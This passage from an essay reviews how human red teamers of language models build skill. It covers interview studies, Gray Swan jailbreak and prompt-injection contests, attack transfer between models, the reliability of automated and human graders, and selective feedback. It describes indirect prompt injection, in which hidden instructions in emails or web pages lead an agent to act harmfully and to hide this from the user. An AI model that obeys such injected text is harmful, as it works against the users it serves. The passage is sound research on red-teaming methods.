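The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. By the time the paper appeared in PLOS ONE in January 2025, many of the interviewees' techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. The habit of trying, reading and adjusting has probably lasted better than the techniques. But conversation with a chatbot is now only part of the work, and the interviews offer little evidence about how people learn to attack agents that browse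 the web and run code.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners and based the questions on datasets and articles they had published, to make it harder for them to remember an idealized version of their work. This improves on unaided self-report, but a published dataset won't remind practitioners of the ideas they abandoned.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) comes closer to measuring skill. In the study, 92 people tried to get past a model's restrictions. Half rated their knowledge of the subject at 5 or below on a ten-point scale, and the other half rated it higher. According to Inie and colleagues, people without special training could do it, but those who rated their knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. Experience may explain the difference, but so may talent, since people who are good at something from the start tend to keep doing it and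 to rate themselves highly.

### Competitions as practice

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people practice this loop for money. Participants attack models whose names the organizers have hidden and see the responses immediately. Several contests concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while working, such as an email or web page. The table compares the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* with the one Dziemian and colleagues analyzed.

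| | Agent challenge, spring 2025 | Indirect prompt injection arena, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The tasks were different, so the similar success rates are a coincidence. In the injection arena, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing.

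The top 50 participants in the arena, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other participants averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes each. Both groups therefore succeeded in about 3% of their attempts.

These figures would look the same if the leaders, whom Dziemian and colleagues describe as skilled, had simply tried sixty times as often. The comparison is rough because the 50 people with the most attempts may not be exactly the 50 with the most successes, and the leaders may have taken on harder scenarios. Still, a high rank reflects persistence at least as much as accuracy.

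Attacks that worked in many situations with only small changes are better evidence of unusual skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of these, and the largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families each came from a single person. Finding such a general attack is different from making thousands of attempts, although the attempts presumably help.

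Participants may have improved with practice even though, for every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. The results combine everyone's attempts, which can hide improvement. Suppose participants make 1,500 attempts on an easy scenario in the first week and succeed in 60 of them (4%). In the second week, they make 900 attempts on the same scenario and succeed in 54 (6%), then make 600 on a harder scenario and succeed in 6 (1%). Their overall success rate is still 4%, even though they have become considerably better.

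A rising rate would be just as hard to interpret, because one person's discovery of a reusable attack can raise it without making anyone better at finding attacks. For some models, successes did increase faster for a while, and Dziemian and colleagues link several of these jumps to such discoveries.

Neither the interviews nor the published competition results show whether individual testers improve over time. Researchers could test this by giving the same people new but equally difficult targets at intervals over a year or so, and comparing their progress with that of people who did not practice in between. The targets would have to be new because testers might otherwise just remember what worked before.

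The model a red teamer practices on probably matters too. Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the rest. None of the attacks they took from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This finding is about attacks, so applying it to people is a guess, but someone who practices only on weak models may well be learning methods that are useless against strong ones.

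Prizes also influence what people practice. The 2025 agent challenge rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. These rewards encourage effort and some originality, but they don't encourage participants to find out how serious a fault is. Paying by the task can be worse. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes crowdworkers who reused a single fill-in-the-blank template, changing a word or two each time, to complete more paid tasks. They made many attempts and got quick results, but probably learned very little.

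Gray Swan has kept running the injection contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a company that co-sponsors the latest one, lists repeated rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. In October, Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes, along with beginners' challenges and training certificates (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. He said an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become "pretty competent without years and years of experience". He also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did. Both claims are plausible, but he runs a company that needs a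 steady supply of participants, and he gave no figures on how quickly beginners improve. A certificate would be more informative if Gray Swan published how certificate holders later performed on targets new to them.

### How hackers and code reviewers learn

Computer security has had longer to train people who look for faults. In *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018) interviewed 15 hackers who look for vulnerabilities legally and 10 software testers. The two groups searched in broadly similar ways but had learned from different experiences. The hackers had practiced on many kinds of software through exercises, online communities and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). The testers had learned mostly from their employers' products. This is an argument for varied practice for AI red teamers, though the evidence is again self-reported.

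Many hackers train with capture-the-flag exercises. The organizers build a program with a deliberate weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. A participant who finds the flag knows at once that the attack worked. In *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), penetration testers credited their intuition partly to these exercises, and also to earlier tests and to having written similar software.

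These exercises are good practice for turning a suspicion into a working attack. They are much less useful for learning to recognize a sound system, because participants know that every challenge has a solution. In an exercise, someone who has made no progress after three hours is always right to keep trying, but a real system may have no fault of the kind they are looking for.

Experiments on code review allow a more direct test of experience, because the researchers know where the flaws are. In one experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. We would expect this if they differed mostly in how readily they reported a flaw (their criterion)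 rather than in how well they could tell real flaws from false ones (their sensitivity).

Another experiment gave 146 people, most of them software developers, code that failed to check its input properly. They were much more likely to notice the flaw when they could see how an attacker might exploit it. Asking them to look again helped, but many still missed it. Detection also depended partly on how often people reviewed code and how much attention they paid to security while writing code. Çalikli and Bacchelli likewise point out that developers often miss even common vulnerabilities that are easy to detect, and that their attitude and habits when reviewing may be part of the reason.

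Years of experience are therefore a poor measure of relevant practice. A developer with ten years in the job may have reviewed very little code for security. Employers who want a good AI tester have the same problem, because five years of building models or breaking into ordinary software may help but doesn't guarantee that a person has practiced the judgments the new job requires.

### Deliberate practice

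The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that people become experts mainly through deliberate practice, and that even relevant experience is not enough. In deliberate practice, a teacher sets exercises that target a particular weakness, and the student repeats them with full concentration and immediate feedback. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, asked violin students in Berlin how long they had practiced alone at each age. By 18, the best had accumulated about 7,400 hours, the good ones about 5,300 and those training to be music teachers about 3,400.

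Ericsson and colleagues distinguished deliberate practice from work, which people do for a reward, and from play, which they do for enjoyment. By this standard, most of what red teamers do is work or play. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and competitors want to win. Someone who wants to win will naturally return to the kind of attack they are already good at, while a teacher might make them spend a month on the kind they always avoid.

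Researchers disagree about how much deliberate practice matters. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined the results of 88 studies. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sports, around 5% in education and 1% or less in the professions. Ericsson's violinists may also have been unusual. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated his study and found that the best violinists had not practiced more than the good ones, although both groups had practiced more than the least accomplished.

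Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice on the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, replied that the 2014 analysis had counted many activities that lacked individual instruction, a clear goal or immediate feedback, and so were not deliberate practice. When they kept only the studies closer to the definition, practice accounted for about 29% of the variation, or about 61% after correcting for measurement error.

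The reply is fair, up to a point. An hour in a lecture hall differs from an hour of practicing scales with a teacher, and counting both as practice will make practice look less useful. But a narrow definition also limits how far the theory applies to most jobs. In all these studies, talented people may also practice more because it goes well for them, so even a strong correlation would not show how much an average person would gain from the same hours.

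Both sides imply that making 50,000 attempts does not show that an AI tester is good. Macnamara and colleagues argue that hours of practice predict professional performance badly. Ericsson argues that hours count only when someone has designed the practice well, and the attempt loop by itself includes no teacher and no plan for correcting weaknesses. The loop does supply a clear goal and immediate results, which give a teacher a promising base to build on.

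### Severity and absence

The evidence that the loop trains people is strongest for finding faults of a kind they can recognize. The loop is much less useful for learning to judge how serious a fault is, because a response shows what the model will produce but not what would happen if someone used it. The red teamers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious offensive output is, and more attempts would not settle the disagreement. One thought that preventing such output was commercially important but doubted that it had much deeper importance, and another dismissed racist output as not worth worrying about. A third thought that a rude answer hardly matters if only the person who provoked it can see it, but does matter when a chatbot sends it to other people.

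Judging severity often takes knowledge that repeated attempts don't provide. A leaderboard, for example, counts a serious fault and a trivial one as one success each. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. They could learn from a lawyer or a doctor who explained which outputs would hurt someone and why.

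Practice at finding faults can also leave people unprepared for systems that have none. When Inie and colleagues' interviewer asked a professional red teamer whether any model could be made to misbehave, the red teamer said yes and struggled to think of a time when their team had failed. Someone with that record has had almost no chance to learn what a system without faults looks like.

Competitions produce many failed attempts, but they don't teach participants whether a target is safe or they just missed the attack that would break it. In the injection arena, participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly, each of the other 24 scenarios withstood about 320. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the average for that model, 320 attempts would all fail about 20% of the time. Some of those 24 scenarios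 may have been safe and others breakable with a better attack, and the organizers couldn't tell participants which were which because they didn't know.

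## Wrong verdicts on whether an attack worked

Red teamers use the grader's verdict to choose what to try next, so quick feedback helps them only if it is right. If the verdict is wrong, they may drop a good tactic or spend weeks perfecting a useless one, and either way they will feel that they are learning.

### How graders reach a verdict

The simplest grader is a rule. A common one searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none. The rule takes little compute and is consistent, but it counts any harmless answer without these phrases as a success. It also records a failure when a model apologizes and then gives the harmful answer.

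Some AI graders are classifiers trained to recognize unsafe text, and others are general language models instructed to grade. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared both types with people's majority verdicts on 596 responses. The classifier flagged 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general models were right 81% to 94% of the time when they flagged a response, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones, so a red teamer who relied on the worst of them would miss most successful attacks.

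Crowdworkers can recognize a joke that a rule would misjudge, but they often can't tell whether technical instructions would work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that the researchers didn't know whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons and drugs. Specialists can check such answers, but they are scarce and expensive, and expertise in one field, such as chemistry, doesn't qualify them to judge another, such as defamation.

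### What counts as success

A model may agree to help build a weapon and then give instructions that would never work. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm.

Whether a grader should count compliance or only dangerous answers depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests has good reason to count useless instructions as a successful attack, since the next model may get the details right, but someone estimating how much danger the current model poses does not. If red teamers are looking for dangerous answers and the grader counts compliance, they will get better at making models produce confident but useless answers.

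Practitioners are often unsure what counts as a violation. One of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said that jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model past its restrictions, "aren't always as harmful as they seem". Two others couldn't decide whether a model that recited Ed Sheeran's lyrics had violated copyright. A researcher working abroad struggled to judge requests about smoking weed because the law was different in his home country.

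Many researchers never choose a definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only 5 developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left it to the AI model that did the grading. Some papers did more than one of these. In the interviews, practitioners who reused an existing dataset usually inherited its categories of harm and rarely challenged them, although one removed 100 copyright requests because he disagreed with the labels. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from another field on red teaming. Most were PhD students, so company teams may do better.

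An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some studies count single attempts, while others make many attempts and count only the best. A tactic that works on 5% of single attempts will succeed 92% of the time if the tester gets 50 independent tries and needs only one to work.

### Eight graders, the same responses

Wan and colleagues gave the same responses to eight graders from published research to see how much the choice of grader matters. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older open models, using two methods of attack. The first author labeled the 1,040 responses from one of the methods, following a written criterion. For serious matters such as weapons, an attack counted as a success if the model agreed and provided steps, even if the steps wouldn't fully work. For less serious matters such as fake news, the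 answer had to be plausible enough to do harm. If a model agreed to explain bomb-making but gave a recipe for sauce, the attack counted as a failure.

By these labels, 48 attacks succeeded and 992 failed. The table shows five of the graders.

| Grader | Misses (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Reported successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 69% |
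| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, answering yes or no | 9 | 8 | 83% |

The search for refusal phrases wrongly counted fewer than 3% of failed attacks as successes, but 40% of the successes it reported were false because failures far outnumbered successes. This share rises as models get better at resisting attacks. If an attack works 0.5% of the time, a grader that catches every success but also passes 1% of failures will be wrong about two-thirds of the successes it reports.

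The phrase search and the HarmBench classifier have similar sensitivity (d′ is about 3.0 and 2.7) and differ mainly in criterion (c is about 0.4 and 1.2). The phrase search would give a red teamer frequent verdicts of success that were often wrong, while the classifier would miss almost half of their successes.

Some errors were concentrated in particular subjects. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation and missed 23 successful attacks of that kind. It also evaluated responses without the requests and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. As a result, it rated the newer of the two models as more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier rated the older one as more vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference between the two.

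All of these misses and false alarms are measured against one person's labels. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that another annotator might have labeled some responses differently, and that their annotator could check code but might believe a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country. Flagging a refusal as a successful attack is plainly a mistake, but some other disagreements come from different definitions of harm.

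### Random error makes learning slower

Suppose two tactics actually succeed 30% and 20% of the time, and the grader misjudges 15% of successes and 15% of failures with either tactic. In 100 attempts with the better tactic, the grader will on average accept 25.5 of the 30 successes and 10.5 of the 70 failures, so the red teamer sees a success rate of 36%. With the worse tactic, it will accept 17 of the 20 successes and 12 of the 80 failures, for a rate of 29%. Both rates are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 7.

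Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. If H is the grader's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, then

reported rate = true rate × H + (1 − true rate) × F.

The difference between the two tactics' reported rates is the true difference multiplied by H − F, which here is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from luck. The number of attempts needed with each tactic is roughly

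7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the red teamer sees and 7.85 reflects the usual statistical standards. With a perfect grader, this gives about 290 attempts per tactic. With the imperfect one it gives about 700, or 2.4 times as many. If the grader were wrong in 25% of cases, the red teamer would need about five times as many.

Someone who knows H and F can recover the true rates by subtracting F from the reported rate and dividing by H − F. For the better tactic, that gives (0.36 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.30. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from responses that both people and the AI grader have labeled. The correction fixes the averages but doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to tell the tactics apart, because dividing by 0.7 enlarges the chance variation as much as the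 gap between them.

Random error is therefore expensive, but a patient red teamer will still learn that the better tactic is better.

### Systematic error teaches the wrong tactic

Collecting more results doesn't help if the grader's errors depend on the tactic. Suppose the grader now recognizes every real success but often mistakes fluent, technical-sounding nonsense for a dangerous answer. When the better tactic fails, the model usually refuses, and the grader counts only 5% of these failures as successes. When the worse tactic fails, the model often produces nonsense, and the grader counts 30% of the failures as successes.

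| | True success rate | Failures wrongly accepted | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tactic | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Worse tactic | 20% | 30% | 44% |

After about 330 attempts with each tactic, the red teamer has an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result that favors the wrong tactic. After 3,000 attempts, such a result is nearly certain. This is a wicked learning environment in Hogarth's sense, even though the feedback is quick and plentiful.

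Something similar happens in published research. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses from five automated attacks on four models. One attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of the same request. On one model, it appeared to be the most successful attack but had the lowest success rate once the researchers corrected for harmless responses that had been counted as harmful. A grader that makes this mistake on only one harmless response in 1,000 is almost certain to make it at least once across 10,000 responses, so such an attack can appear to succeed against a model that never gave a harmful answer.

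The same work reports that AI graders performed only slightly better than a coin flip, but this result describes doubtful cases rather than graders' overall accuracy. People labeled only the responses that another AI grader had already flagged as harmful, and the main comparison of graders used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. That leaves out most of the obvious refusals, which graders should find easy. The labels also counted compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong, so a grader that looked for accurate instructions would have scored badly. The result still matters to red teamers, who depend on a grader most in doubtful cases.

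Correcting the rates can also go wrong. In one of Fiedler's tests, which used exam questions rather than attacks, the AI grader was much better at judging one model's answers than another's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models gave the wrong answer, with high confidence, about which model was more accurate. A red team that uses such a correction to compare tactics therefore needs to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each tactic.

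### How well people agree

Most of these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, although people also disagree. The simplest measure is how often two people give the same verdict, but this is misleading when successes are rare. If two graders each label 5% of responses as successes at random, they will agree on 90.5% of the responses. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

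Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two graders agreed on 95% of the responses, their kappa would be only about 0.47.

In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* measured how well raters agreed on 1,000 conversations in which crowdworkers had attacked a model. Three reviewers and the original attacker rated each attack's success on a five-point scale, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The attackers seem to have judged their own attempts somewhat differently from the reviewers, and a red teamer who works alone has only their own judgment to learn from.

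Annotators in some newer projects have agreed much more closely. Three annotators for *JailMeter* (2026) had a kappa of 0.86 on 100 responses, but they only had to decide whether each response was a complete, clear and relevant answer to the malicious question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports kappas from 0.64 to 1.00. Agreement was perfect on refusals, which software had flagged before people checked them, and weakest on whether a response was helpful and showed understanding. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with 2022, but people evidently agree more easily on whether a model answered than on how good or bad the answer was.

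The same person can also give different ratings to equivalent requests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and an equivalent request 0. In four other pairs, one request was more harmful than the other, and in 7.9% of cases people rated the less harmful request more than 15 points higher.

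These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters scored the requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The verdict therefore depends on who is on the panel, but the consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who gives almost everything 100 is very consistent and also raises the average. The study of equivalent wording used only three pairs, and people were rating requests rather than a model's responses.

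Inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which Ghafouri and colleagues offer as evidence that carelessness alone wasn't the cause. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits also explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a red team couldn't easily screen out unreliable graders when hiring.

### Disagreement about values

One objection is that much of this disagreement reflects different views about what an AI system should say, rather than error. A grader who disagrees with the majority may have thought about the question more carefully.

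*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages, written as if from people with mental health problems. They had detailed written scales and a 90-minute session to practice and discuss differences. Their agreement was still poor, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They agreed least on responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be especially dangerous.

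The disagreement followed a pattern. On one of the eight scales, which measured how clearly the AI system stated its limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of them a 2. In an interview, the strict psychiatrist said that a high score required the system to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought it was enough for the system to suggest professional help and not claim to be providing therapy.

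Neither psychiatrist misread the responses, so averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a score neither would have given. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements, which is true when the disagreement is about what the system ought to say. But if a developer decided that every response must include an explicit reminder, the two psychiatrists would probably agree almost perfectly about which responses included one. Requiring the reminder would still be a value judgment, but red teamers could learn to apply the rule reliably.

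Asking a rater the same question more than once can help distinguish values from error. The strict psychiatrist applied the same standard hundreds of times, but a person who rates the same reactor request 100 and then 0 isn't expressing a minority view about nuclear safety. Consistent ratings don't rule out error, because someone who misunderstands the instructions may misunderstand them in the same way every time.

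### Instructions change the results too

A success rate also depends on what the red teamers were told to do. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. Some instructions did not define what counted as harmful, while others listed and defined categories of harm.

They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name different harms at different levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran every attack against five models. This produced 22,500 responses, of which 20,812 remained after the researchers excluded faulty ones.

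| Feature of the instructions | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% | 18.7% |

Short and long instructions produced more successes than medium-length ones (18.0% and 19.2%, compared with 14.9%). Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model did (1.31).

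The experiment assigned the type of harm and the level of detail by design, so the evidence for their effects is fairly strong. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because only some of the five original instructions included them, and other differences between the instructions may explain the results. A single AI grader judged every response, so an instruction that led to more convincing nonsense could have looked better.

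Nobody has shown that people respond to instructions in the same way. If they do, a red team that rewrites its instructions between exercises can't conclude from a higher success rate that its members have become more skilled.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to write down what counts as a success, including whether a compliant but useless answer does. This keeps graders from each inventing a standard, but the improvement may be modest. Wan and colleagues' yes-or-no AI grader had a kappa of 0.81 with the human labels when its instructions included criteria, and 0.76 with different instructions that had none. Feffer and colleagues' results also suggest treating graders and attackers differently. Graders need the definition, but attackers may search more productively with examples, though this is a guess that hasn't been tested on people.

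Having several graders judge each response works well against random error. If three graders are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. The red teamer in the earlier example would then need 1.4 times as many attempts as with a perfect grader, instead of 2.4. But each attempt needs three verdicts, so the total amount of grading goes up. This is worthwhile when attempts take a lot of time or money and grading takes little.

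Like averaging, a majority vote can't correct an error that the graders share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, AI graders were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. When all the other graders misjudged a response, the remaining grader's reported accuracy was only 17% to 30%. Combining a person with an AI grader may therefore help more than adding another AI grader, as long as the person doesn't see the AI's verdict first.

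Specialists are most useful for questions of fact, such as whether a chemical procedure would work. To save their time, a team could send them the responses on which other graders disagree. In Wan and colleagues' data, the eight graders disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 responses, which included 39 of the 48 real successes. The specialist should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, since graders who all make the same error won't disagree. When specialists disagree about values, the team needs someone with the authority to set the policy, and it should record the dissent so that red teamers know the ruling was a choice.

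*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends repeating an attack until the grader has flagged several responses to a request, instead of stopping at the first. If 40% of flagged responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that the attack worked at least once is 40% with one flagged response and 92% with five. But if the grader flagged all five because it mistakes the same kind of nonsense for a dangerous answer, collecting more won't help, and someone who knows the subject will have to read the responses.

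## Missed failures and the feedback that never comes

When a tester reports a fault, a developer usually tries to reproduce it or a colleague argues that it doesn't count, so the tester soon learns whether the report was right. Nobody checks the faulty outputs a tester lets pass, so testers hear about their hits and false alarms but almost never about their misses. Psychologists call it selective feedback when people learn the truth about only some cases, usually those they flagged. Most of the research on selective feedback comes from hiring, medicine and laboratory tasks, so it applies to AI testers only by analogy.

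### How a poor judge gets good results

In 1978, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people have so much confidence in judgments that research had shown to be poor. They looked at judgments that lead to an action, such as hiring. An employer sees how the people they hired turn out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. In a later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), they explained that an employer can get encouraging results without any skill, because the results also depend on the base rate of suitable applicants, the share of applicants accepted, and what the employer does for people after hiring them.

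The share of a reviewer's reports that are correct depends on the base rate of faults as well as on skill. Suppose an automated filter sends a reviewer 100 suspicious outputs, of which 70 are faulty, and the reviewer picks 50 to report by tossing a coin. On average, 35 of those reports will be correct. The reviewer sees a 70% success rate and never hears about the 35 faulty outputs that got through. Now suppose Tester A, who catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound outputs, reads 1,000 ordinary outputs, of which 50 are faulty. Tester A will report 40 faulty outputs and 190 sound ones, so only 17% of the reports will be correct. The success rate the coin tosser sees is about four times Tester A's.

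Testers who report fewer cases also see better results. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs are faulty, Tester A will make 320 reports and half will be right. A second tester with the same sensitivity who reports only the most blatant cases, catching 20% of the faults, will make about 45 reports, of which 40 will be right. The second tester will feel like an excellent judge despite missing 160 faults, compared with Tester A's 40.

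Einhorn and Hogarth use the example of a waiter to show how acting on a judgment can affect the outcome. The waiter believes he can spot good tippers, so he gives them better service, and they tip well, perhaps because of the service. Similarly, an auditor who distrusts a model may ask for an extra week of testing and treat any faults found as evidence that the distrust was justified, when the extra week might have turned up just as many faults in a model they trusted.

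The waiter could find out by giving some of the promising customers poor service and some of the unpromising ones good service, but he would risk losing tips. An auditor could similarly spend some of the extra days on models chosen at random from those that seemed fine. A manager may well object, since most of those days would look wasted.

People also remember outcomes more easily as counts than as proportions, because to know a proportion they must also keep track of the times when nothing happened. A red teamer can easily recall the twelve serious faults they found last year but has no memory of the ones they missed.

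An experiment in *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* measured how partial information affects confidence. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between options and said how likely they were to have chosen the better one. When they were trying to win money and saw only the result of their own choice, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 percentage points. The gap was only 2.5 points when they also saw what the other option would have paid. But when they were trying to avoid losses, they were hardly overconfident even with partial information.

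Positive feedback can also make people overestimate how much they have learned. In the experiment reported in *Judgments of learning are significantly higher*, people who got feedback on their better attempts believed they had learned more than people who got feedback on their worse ones, although both groups had learned equally well. A red team that circulates only its best finds may be giving its members the same false impression.

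### How people fill the gap

Selective feedback does less harm in some experiments than this reasoning suggests. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin et al., 2007) found that people who had learned from selective feedback performed no worse than others. They seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from their general knowledge of the task, so the result depends on what they fill in.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, simulated this with a judge who adjusts their criterion, the line for reporting a case, after each mistake. The judge moves the line up a little after a false alarm, toward the case they got wrong, and down after a miss. With feedback on every case, the two corrections balance and the line settles near the best position.

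Ghaffarzadegan then removed the feedback on unreported cases and had the judge assume that all of those decisions were correct. Only false alarms could move the line, so it kept rising and the judge reported fewer and fewer cases. The opposite assumption, that every unreported case was a mistake, pushed the line much too low. Sensitivity is fixed in this model, so the problem is entirely in the criterion, which is where the judge sets the line.

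Real people did better than the simulated judge. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, compared people who got feedback after every decision with people who got it only after saying yes. The base rate, the share of cases where the right answer was yes, was 20%, 50% or 80%. After 300 trials, the group with selective feedback performed only slightly worse. They said yes too rarely when the base rate was 50% or 80%. At 20%, they eventually said yes about as often as the other group, but took longer to reach that rate.

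This is fairly good news for red teamers who sort outputs, since they may get through 300 in a week. But faults can be much rarer than one in five. At a rate of 0.5%, 300 outputs would contain one or two faults. Auditors judge so few models that they would take years to reach 300 models.

People's goals also affect whether they correct mistaken beliefs. In two experiments in *Living and Learning* (2012), people with mistaken beliefs about job applicants chose whom to hire. When the task was to perform well, they hired few applicants and kept their mistaken beliefs, because the people they hired seemed to confirm those beliefs. When the task was to learn, they hired more applicants and corrected their beliefs. Those who hired fewer people also came to think that fewer applicants were suitable.

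Testers who report few failures may conclude that failures are rare. A red team could ask trainees to report anything doubtful for the first few weeks and have someone check every report. That would produce a lot of false alarms, but the trainees would get feedback on many cases they would otherwise have let pass.

Weather forecasters, by contrast, learn the outcome whatever they predict. If they forecast a dry day and it rains, they know by the evening. That feedback helps explain why, as Larrick and Feiler report, it rained 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain.

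### What years of practice do

Doctors and therapists make thousands of judgments and often don't learn how they turned out. If experience alone were enough to improve judgment, more experienced practitioners should still be clearly better.

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 studies that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. In 32 of the studies, doctors who had practiced longer did worse on every measure. In another 13 they did worse on some measures, and 13 studies found no relationship. In two studies performance rose with experience and then fell, and in the remaining two more experienced doctors did better on at least one measure. Choudhry called the results "paradoxical" in the Harvard Gazette (2005). These counts show the direction of the relationship but not its size.

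In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Spengler and colleagues (2009) combined 75 studies of judgments that 4,607 clinicians made about mental health and related matters, such as diagnoses. More experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. That would put the average experienced clinician ahead of about 55% of the less experienced ones, where 50% would mean no difference. Spengler and colleagues counted education as well as clinical work as experience, so the gain from practice alone may be smaller.

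Both reviews mostly compare different people. Simon Goldberg and colleagues (2016) instead followed the same therapists over time in *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (He is not the Goldberg who compared clinicians with formulas.) The study covered 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with almost five years of results per therapist on average. Some therapists got better, but on average patients improved very slightly less as their therapists gained experience, by around 0.01 standard deviations a year.

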